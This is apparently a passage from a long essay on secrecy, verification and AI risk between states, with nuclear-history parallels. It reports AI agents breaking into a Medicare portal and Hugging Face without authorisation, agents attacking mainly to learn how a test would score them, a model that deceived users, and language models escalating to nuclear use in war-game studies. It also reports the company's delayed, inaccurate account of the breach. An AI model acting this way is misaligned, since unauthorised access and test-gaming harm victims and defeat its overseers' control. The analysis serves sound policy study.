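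Bohr's argument for openness is much stronger for the purposes and dangers of AI projects than for model weights. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium and a factory, but someone with a copy of the weights needs only computers. Two governments could tell each other what they are building and what has gone wrong without handing anything to criminals, though each would want some way to check what the other said.

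### How inspection can expose a state

The "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe see in AI, where any useful inspection would reveal too much, has a parallel in ordinary arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Vaynman and Andrew Coe, another political scientist, explain that checking is difficult even when both sides would save money by disarming, because the more inspectors see, the more they learn about how to attack the country. An agreement is possible only if catching cheats takes no more access than a state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman think that it usually takes more, and they find the same problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq.

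After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of them but kept obstructing the inspectors, particularly at sites connected with his own security. Western governments took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But he also had reason to fear for his life. American and British aircraft bombed his security services in December 1998, and newspapers reported the next month that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

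An inspector who learns how a data centre is powered, cooled and networked knows most of what a saboteur would want to know. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, because they expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspectors, but that threat also gives each state a better reason to refuse them.

The two sides can sometimes lower *a*. Under the START treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed something similar for AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would test a sample of the chips at a site both sides trusted, without taking the model away. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could itself help to monitor agreements. An AI inspector might examine everything, report only whether the inspected side had broken a rule, and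 then delete what it had seen. But each side would have to be sure that the inspector wasn't secretly working for the other, and that may be no easier than with a human inspector.

### Can spying be a moral good?

Spies deceive people and break other countries' laws, but what they learn can reassure a government that its rival isn't preparing to attack. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles. "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor," President Johnson said of the satellites' findings in 1967. In the arms agreements of 1972 the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Because each openly accepted from the other what it did itself, satellite spying passes Bok's tests better than most kinds of spying.

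Information that calms one government can alarm another. In October 1961 a senior American official announced how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons, and some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Photographs used to count an enemy's missiles can also be used to target them.

Spying on AI is less likely to reassure anyone. To learn what is running inside a data centre, a government needs hackers or informers. A hacker who can read a laboratory's test results may well be able to copy its model weights too, and the laboratory can't tell which he wanted or whether he left malicious code behind. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Watching from outside is therefore fairly easy to justify, but breaking in is much harder to justify,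 even for a government that only wants reassurance, although good evidence that Beijing was not racing would greatly benefit both countries.

### How open should AI research be?

Nick Bostrom's 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* divides openness into parts: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, by spreading the benefits of AI sooner. The danger is that near the end of a race, sharing code and scientific results lets competitors draw level, so a leader who pauses for safety loses the lead. Openness about safety techniques and goals has less of this drawback, and he thought it plausibly good in both the short and the long term. He added that whether openness is good overall may depend on whether one cares mainly about people alive now, who gain from faster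 progress, or about all future generations, who lose most from a catastrophe.

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case because nobody can take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Supporters of open models answer that outside researchers can examine them, that hospitals can run them without sending patients' data to a company, and that they stop a few firms from controlling the technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Before OpenAI published the weights of two models that August, its researchers retrained the larger one to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that it added little to what existing open models could do.

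That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it allows the danger to build up. If ten successive releases each added 5 percent to what criminals could do, each would look harmless, but together they would add more than 60 percent. American restraint would also have limited effect while Chinese companies publish their best models. With an average gap of seven months, a dangerous ability an American company keeps to itself in January may be free to download by August. The delay is still useful if people use it to fix the weaknesses the ability would exploit.

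Sharing safety research with a rival is easier to defend, and it has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States fitted some of its weapons with electronic locks that stopped anyone from arming them without a code. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the principle in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning applies to losing control of AI. In the earlier example of two projects that each had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape was 19 percent. If one country shared a method that halved the other's risk, that chance would fall to 14.5 percent.

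One objection to sharing safety techniques is that a method for making AI obey its operators also makes it more useful to an army. Another is that describing how a monitor catches misbehaving agents may teach future agents to avoid it. In 2025, Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined where rivals could safely cooperate. They favoured work on verification and shared safety procedures, which reveals less than work on the models themselves. These areas are narrower than Bostrom's category of safety techniques, but they are probably a better place for hostile governments to start.

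Companies can also keep their most powerful systems for internal use. A model that is very good at hacking does less harm if criminals can't get hold of it. But Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use such systems to speed up its own research and gain great power before anyone outside noticed. A company can withhold a model and still disclose that it exists, what it can do and how the company is using it. A Californian law of September 2025 took this approach, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

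Withholding a model also doesn't prevent it from affecting people outside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI made the cautious decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it tended to deceive users, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. But three months earlier, another model that OpenAI never meant to release had broken into an Australian government website during training and evaluation.

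### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

OpenAI asked an agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent, an experimental model, lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. When it couldn't find the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

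Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The dates are Australian.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia, which runs the portal; later a minister and security officials |
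| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office as well |

OpenAI didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days, so it wasn't keeping a secret during that time. Its fault then was letting agents act on the live internet without monitoring that would catch them. It found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack.

The 29 days that followed are much harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. But it could have sent a short private warning in August, marked as preliminary, without telling criminals or rivals anything. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

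OpenAI's account was inaccurate despite the delay. Its email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this to their minister. Later in September the company said the model had retrieved some. The email also went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

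In OpenAI's defence, it found the breach itself and reported it voluntarily, and Kwon agreed that Australia might otherwise never have discovered it. The government described the consequences as minor. If honest companies are punished for reporting, others will learn to say nothing. This is a good argument for treating prompt reporters leniently, but Australians still depended entirely on the goodwill of a foreign company, which is when Bok thought secrecy most needs a justification. American aviation has a workable compromise. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes have generally escaped penalties, and their reports help to prevent accidents.

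The government also kept the breach from the public. At first it had a good reason, since publicity could have attracted other intruders to the portal. That reason no longer applied once Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. Three days later, an official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". Taking a few days to check other systems and brief ministers is defensible, but the government itself soon complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government's first public account was also too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the agents' visits to three other government websites "entirely normal". OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system.

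### Who decides what to report?

OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a little investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable, so an incident like the Australian one would probably have had no deadline.

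OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with their own messages, and the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities. A similar Australian rule, if it had covered the Medicare breach, would have required a report by about 17 August. The Next Web grants that the code doesn't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm, such as the wiki incident.

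A disclosure rule that covers only harm would miss useful warnings. OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. OpenAI judged this incident too minor to disclose because the information the agents obtained seemed to be public. But a failed break-in is nearly as good evidence of what an agent will attempt as a successful one. The companies that build these agents have an interest in setting the disclosure threshold high, so somebody else should set it.

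On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. One was to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting it did not yet create any duty to report. HeadTopics adds that companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, which seems inconsistent with its demand for openness from OpenAI.

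Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic has not named the three organisations that its agents broke into. Withholding the names may be right if the victims prefer it, since the public can still learn what the agents did.

Rivalry between states is a poor reason for hiding failures. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported OpenAI's apology on the day it appeared (*OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026), and nothing in the report would help a Chinese laboratory build a better model. During the Cold War both sides hid the same nuclear accident. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people from their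 homes, many of them months later, without telling them why. The CIA learned of the accident within a few years but didn't publicise it either. Critics later suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. Neither government gained much security from the silence, and engineers elsewhere lost a chance to learn from the explosion.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September will be useful only if each government hears about accidents from its own companies, so both governments need to require companies to report them.

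## May decisions that could lead to war be left to AI?

An AI accident is most dangerous when a government mistakes it for an attack, and governments may come to rely on AI to tell one from the other. States make the gravest decisions of this kind through *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, computers and procedures they use to detect an attack, decide on a response and order a launch. No government openly proposes to let a computer start a nuclear war, but AI could make one more or less likely even if a person always gives the order.

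### Where AI can enter

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen. Once warning crews have checked the signal and reached the president, he may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch his own land-based missiles before the warheads arrive. Nuclear states are therefore drawn to anything that saves time.

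| Task | What AI might do | How it could slow escalation | How it could speed escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell missile launches from clouds, space rockets and sensor faults | Catches false alarms sooner | Produces errors that crews can't explain in time |
| Analysis | Track a rival's missiles, submarines and troops | Shows that the rival isn't preparing to attack | Makes the rival fear a first strike |
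| Advice | Predict the rival's response and rank the options | Finds a way out that tired officials missed | Favours forceful options, and officials defer to it |
| Launch | Pass on orders, or fire without them | Lets leaders wait, because retaliation is certain | Turns one error into a war |

Armies already use AI to analyse intelligence and pick out objects in drone footage. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, points out that recognising a target is different from deciding to destroy it. In practice it can be hard to keep the two separate, because a commander who sees only the computer's label for a dot on a screen has little else to base the decision on.

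False alarms remain a problem even with better sensors, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a real attack comes once a century and the warning system raises a false alarm once a decade. Over a hundred years a crew will see ten false alarms and one real one, so an alarm is about 9 percent likely to be real. Now suppose that during a crisis the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an attack this week. The chance of a false alarm in any given week is only about 0.2 percent, so an alarm that week is about 98 percent likely to be real. The crew should probably believe an alarm in a crisis but not the same alarm in a quiet year. A computer can do this calculation instantly, but somebody has to supply the 10 percent, which is a judgment about another government's intentions based on almost no data.

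### What Petrov did

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

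Petrov's story is good evidence for keeping people in the warning system, since he dealt with an error that its designers had not foreseen. It doesn't prove that he prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader would all have had to act on his report, and radar would still have shown no missiles. It also doesn't prove that people in general are good at catching such errors. Petrov had an engineer's training, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have reported an attack.

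On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data from an exercise into the live system. Petrov's best-known reason for doubting his own warning, that a real attack would be larger, would have made this one more believable. Crews discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, which took several minutes. Independent evidence and the time to examine it protected both countries at least as much as human instinct did. An AI system that combined all the sensors into a single assessment might save some of those minutes, but it would leave the crew with less evidence to check it against.

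### Why a state might automate retaliation

Deterrence requires a rival to believe that even a successful surprise attack would bring retaliation. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow within minutes and kill everyone with the authority to order a launch. Soviet engineers answered with Perimeter, sometimes called the Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later described how it operated:

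1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. If they found any, and the links to the General Staff had gone dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

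Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers and decided against it.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, whereas without it he might feel he had to fire at once. This is the best argument for automating retaliation, and it doesn't depend on frightening the enemy. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system can't have done much to deter Washington.

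Announcing an automated nuclear launch system might make a threat more believable. In 2025 Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. Respondents tended to find the threats more credible when they were backed by an automated system. A state with a small arsenal that it can't hide is probably the most tempted to announce one. A North Korean law of 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it doesn't say that a computer would carry this out.

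A good president who automates retaliation still faces a version of the difficulty Kavka described, of sincerely intending a retaliation that she knows would be wrong. She has to switch the system on, and by doing so she chooses the retaliation in advance and gives up the chance to change her mind. Anyone who agrees with Kavka that retaliating would be wrong should welcome the officers in Perimeter's bunker, because they might refuse to launch, even though that possibility weakens the threat.

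### Who would answer for it?

Just war theory requires that someone be responsible for the people a war kills. In *Killer Robots* (2007) the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible for a massacre by a weapon that chose its own targets. Its programmers might have warned that it would sometimes behave unpredictably. The officer who sent it into battle didn't choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this problem the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control but who aren't mature enough to take the blame themselves. He concluded that using the weapons would be wrong.

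Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that we already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a freak storm destroys a bridge that engineers built to a standard society has agreed, people may die although nobody did anything wrong. On this view, a state may use an autonomous weapon that is reliable enough, and officials are responsible for setting the standard and keeping to it. An officer who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is also to blame for the risk, even if he did not choose whom it would harm.

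These replies are strong where a state automates a launch, because a few identifiable officials have to approve the system. A responsibility gap is more likely when an AI system advises the person who decides. Suppose a president launches because a system reported 98 percent confidence that an attack was under way. He will say that he relied on the best system available, and its engineers will say that the decision was his. The American scholar Madeleine Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a collision, he takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. After a nuclear war there might be no court to assign blame, so responsibility does more good beforehand, when officials who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to look for one.

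Officials may not check an AI's advice carefully. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have held fire but launched, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery killed an American pilot.

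In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who relies on AI too readily, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew nothing about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little, as most presidents and generals probably do, were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot.

### The case for machines

People make terrible mistakes too, many of them out of fear. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain believed them. Leaders can also be unfit to decide. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger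 put off a call from the British prime minister because, he told an aide, President Nixon was "loaded".

A computer doesn't get drunk or tired, or want revenge. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could fight more humanely than soldiers, partly because a robot needn't fire first to save itself. The equivalent in nuclear command would be a system that kept reporting what its sensors showed, for example that a plane was climbing, even when the people in the room had come to believe otherwise.

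Many people feel that killing on a nuclear scale needs a human decision, however reliable machines become. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack both morality and mortality. His argument is more persuasive for a robot facing one soldier than for a missile aimed at a city, because whoever fires the missile will know nothing about the people it kills, and a human decision to fire it leaves them no better off.

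A better reason for insisting on a human decision is that a person can refuse. But armed forces work hard to prevent refusals. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Human conscience as a safeguard therefore depends mainly on people near the top of the chain of command, or on people like Petrov whose job is to judge the evidence.

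Nobody can recall a missile launched in error, but retaliating a day late does little harm if some of the state's missiles are at sea, where the attacker can't find them. A state with secure submarines therefore has good reason to let AI raise doubts about a launch, and very little reason to let it start one. A state without them would find this harder to accept, because it might lose its whole arsenal while it waited.

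### Language models in simulated crises

The argument that machines don't panic assumes they would be calm in the way a wise adviser is. Several researchers have tested this by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all.

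Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, so a model could bluff. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model's side knew it was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

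At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table gives each model's figures for the fourteen sides it played, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
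| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made its choice more violent. In one of these games, it had ordered several strikes on military targets, which it described as "controlled", and the accident turned them into a full nuclear attack.

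GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most with circumstances. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons on 17 percent of the sides it played and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. After nuclear threats and strikes, opponents reduced their own level of violence only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Khrushchev and Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions on both sides, which models like these might not have recommended.

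There are good reasons not to treat the 95 percent as a forecast. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and they had winners and losers, which a real nuclear war might not. Some instructions encouraged boldness, for instance by telling a player that the opportunity might not come again. There were only twenty-one games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story. All three companies have since released stronger models. A model may also treat a war game as fiction and behave differently when a general asks it for advice about a real war.

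But Reid Pauly, who studied declassified American war games from the Cold War, found that the officials and officers who took part were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even though no one would really die. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. So the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the whole difference between models and people. Payne suggests that the models may be more aggressive because they lack fear, which did much to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. That would count against the claim that machines are safer because they don't panic. Another possible reason is that the models learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

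An earlier experiment, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found similar dangers in much weaker models. Each of five language models ran a world of eight imaginary countries over a series of turns. All five tended to build up arms and escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot polite and cautious, and one of its explanations for a nuclear attack was that it wanted peace in the world.

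The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is probably the most useful result for governments. An army that tested an adviser in exercises with plenty of time might find it almost too cautious, come to trust it, and then get very different advice at the worst point of a real crisis. The tests therefore need to include deadlines and the prospect of defeat. Even a model that passes them will have shown restraint only in games.

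### When a rival's AI breaks in

AI can also cause a crisis without advising anyone. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score them.

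Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese electricity company and Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 17 July. American officials could truthfully have answered that they had ordered nothing and knew of nothing. Three days later, OpenAI's conclusion would have given Chinese officials good reason to think they had been lied to.

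In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, "it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial would provide little assurance, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would deny it too.

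A state in this position can start with measures that make sense whether or not the intrusion was deliberate, such as disconnecting the affected machines, restoring them from backups, putting its defences on alert and asking the other government to explain. It should not retaliate, or do anything else that only a deliberate attack would justify, until it has evidence that the attack was deliberate. Waiting is hardest if the intruder is inside the networks that control nuclear weapons, since a stray agent there might look like the start of a first strike. Even then, a state with submarines at sea can usually wait without losing its ability to retaliate.

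If "our AI did it" were an excuse, any government could hack its rival and blame an agent. The owner of an AI system should therefore be liable for the damage it does, whatever the intention. Space law has a precedent. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. A 1972 convention makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Canada claimed about six million dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million, without either side having to treat the crash as an attack.

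A similar rule for AI would require the owner's government to stop the agents, pay for the damage and hand over the records of what they did. Handing over the records would be the hard part, because they might reveal how the laboratory trains and tests its models. But a government that refused to provide any would give its rival a reason to suspect the worst.

### What states have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other nuclear states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, don't appear to have made an equally explicit public promise.

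On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the next day Scott Bessent announced a broader promise on television. According to AsiaOne, he said the two presidents had ruled out starting any major military operation unless a person took part in the decision. The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Volny notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems. For now, the military part of the promise is known largely from Bessent's remarks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

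Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen that day and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and no one must start one. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date or format. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said much the same 41 years earlier. Repeating it has some value now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has ended, but it does not commit anyone to keeping AI out of a launch decision.

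The most practical agreement came in September, when Washington and Beijing said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

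It matters who is at each end of a communication channel between rival states. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and the alert reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. Economic officials have so far led the AI talks between China and the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within the trade consultations, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. They are senior enough to reach their presidents, but a warning about a stray AI agent in a military network would have to reach the officers watching that network within minutes.

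A channel between governments helps only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing may see refusing to talk as a way to show anger. That is tolerable after a balloon is shot down, but much more dangerous during an intrusion that neither government understands. The two governments could agree in advance to answer every call about AI incidents, even during other disputes.

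The two sides had promised a second exchange by November. UDN reported that they had set it for the 27th, and Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. There seems to be no public confirmation that the meeting took place and no account of any results. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible start, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so rules that began at release would have come too late.

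The promise of human involvement also needs to be more specific. Volny asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The Patriot crews in Iraq had the final say, but the airmen still died. Petrov had another source of evidence, a few minutes to think and a job that allowed him to disagree with the computer. A government could write those conditions into its own procedures without revealing secrets, for example by requiring that no launch rest on a warning that only an AI system can interpret. Its rival couldn't easily check that it had done so, but each government has a strong reason of its own to keep such a rule, because it would be the first to suffer if its computers started a war by mistake.

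## What do scientists and engineers owe?

Petrov could disagree with the computer because his job was to judge its warnings. The people who design such systems have to decide earlier whether to build them, for whom and on what terms. The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced the same questions, and some acted on very different answers.

### What the atomic scientists did

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a private dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day fighting Germany. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had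 abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, responded with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still told him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

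Other scientists stayed and tried to change how the bomb would be used. In June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the government. Their chairman, James Franck, had resigned his professorship in Germany in 1933 in protest against the Nazis. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before anyone used it on a city. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control atomic weapons. Even if no agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should delay the start of an arms race, because its lead was still growing. Days later, Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

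Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition. His first version, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. He softened it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people signed it, but Truman never saw it. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks the officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

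Two other scientists at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, trusted Soviet policy completely. According to the confession a prosecutor read in court, he believed the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other (Stars and Stripes, 1950). Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American, later said he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war (Los Angeles Times, *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*).

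Fuchs and Hall both said they had first meant to reveal only that the project existed. Fuchs (1950), in *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, said that the Russians then asked for details and he supplied them, including the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. Hall's biographers say that he also gave away the method for setting off that bomb. Telling Stalin that the project existed is defensible, since Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell him openly. But once a spy has begun, he can't easily limit what his contacts ask for, and neither Fuchs nor Hall could know what Stalin would do with a bomb.

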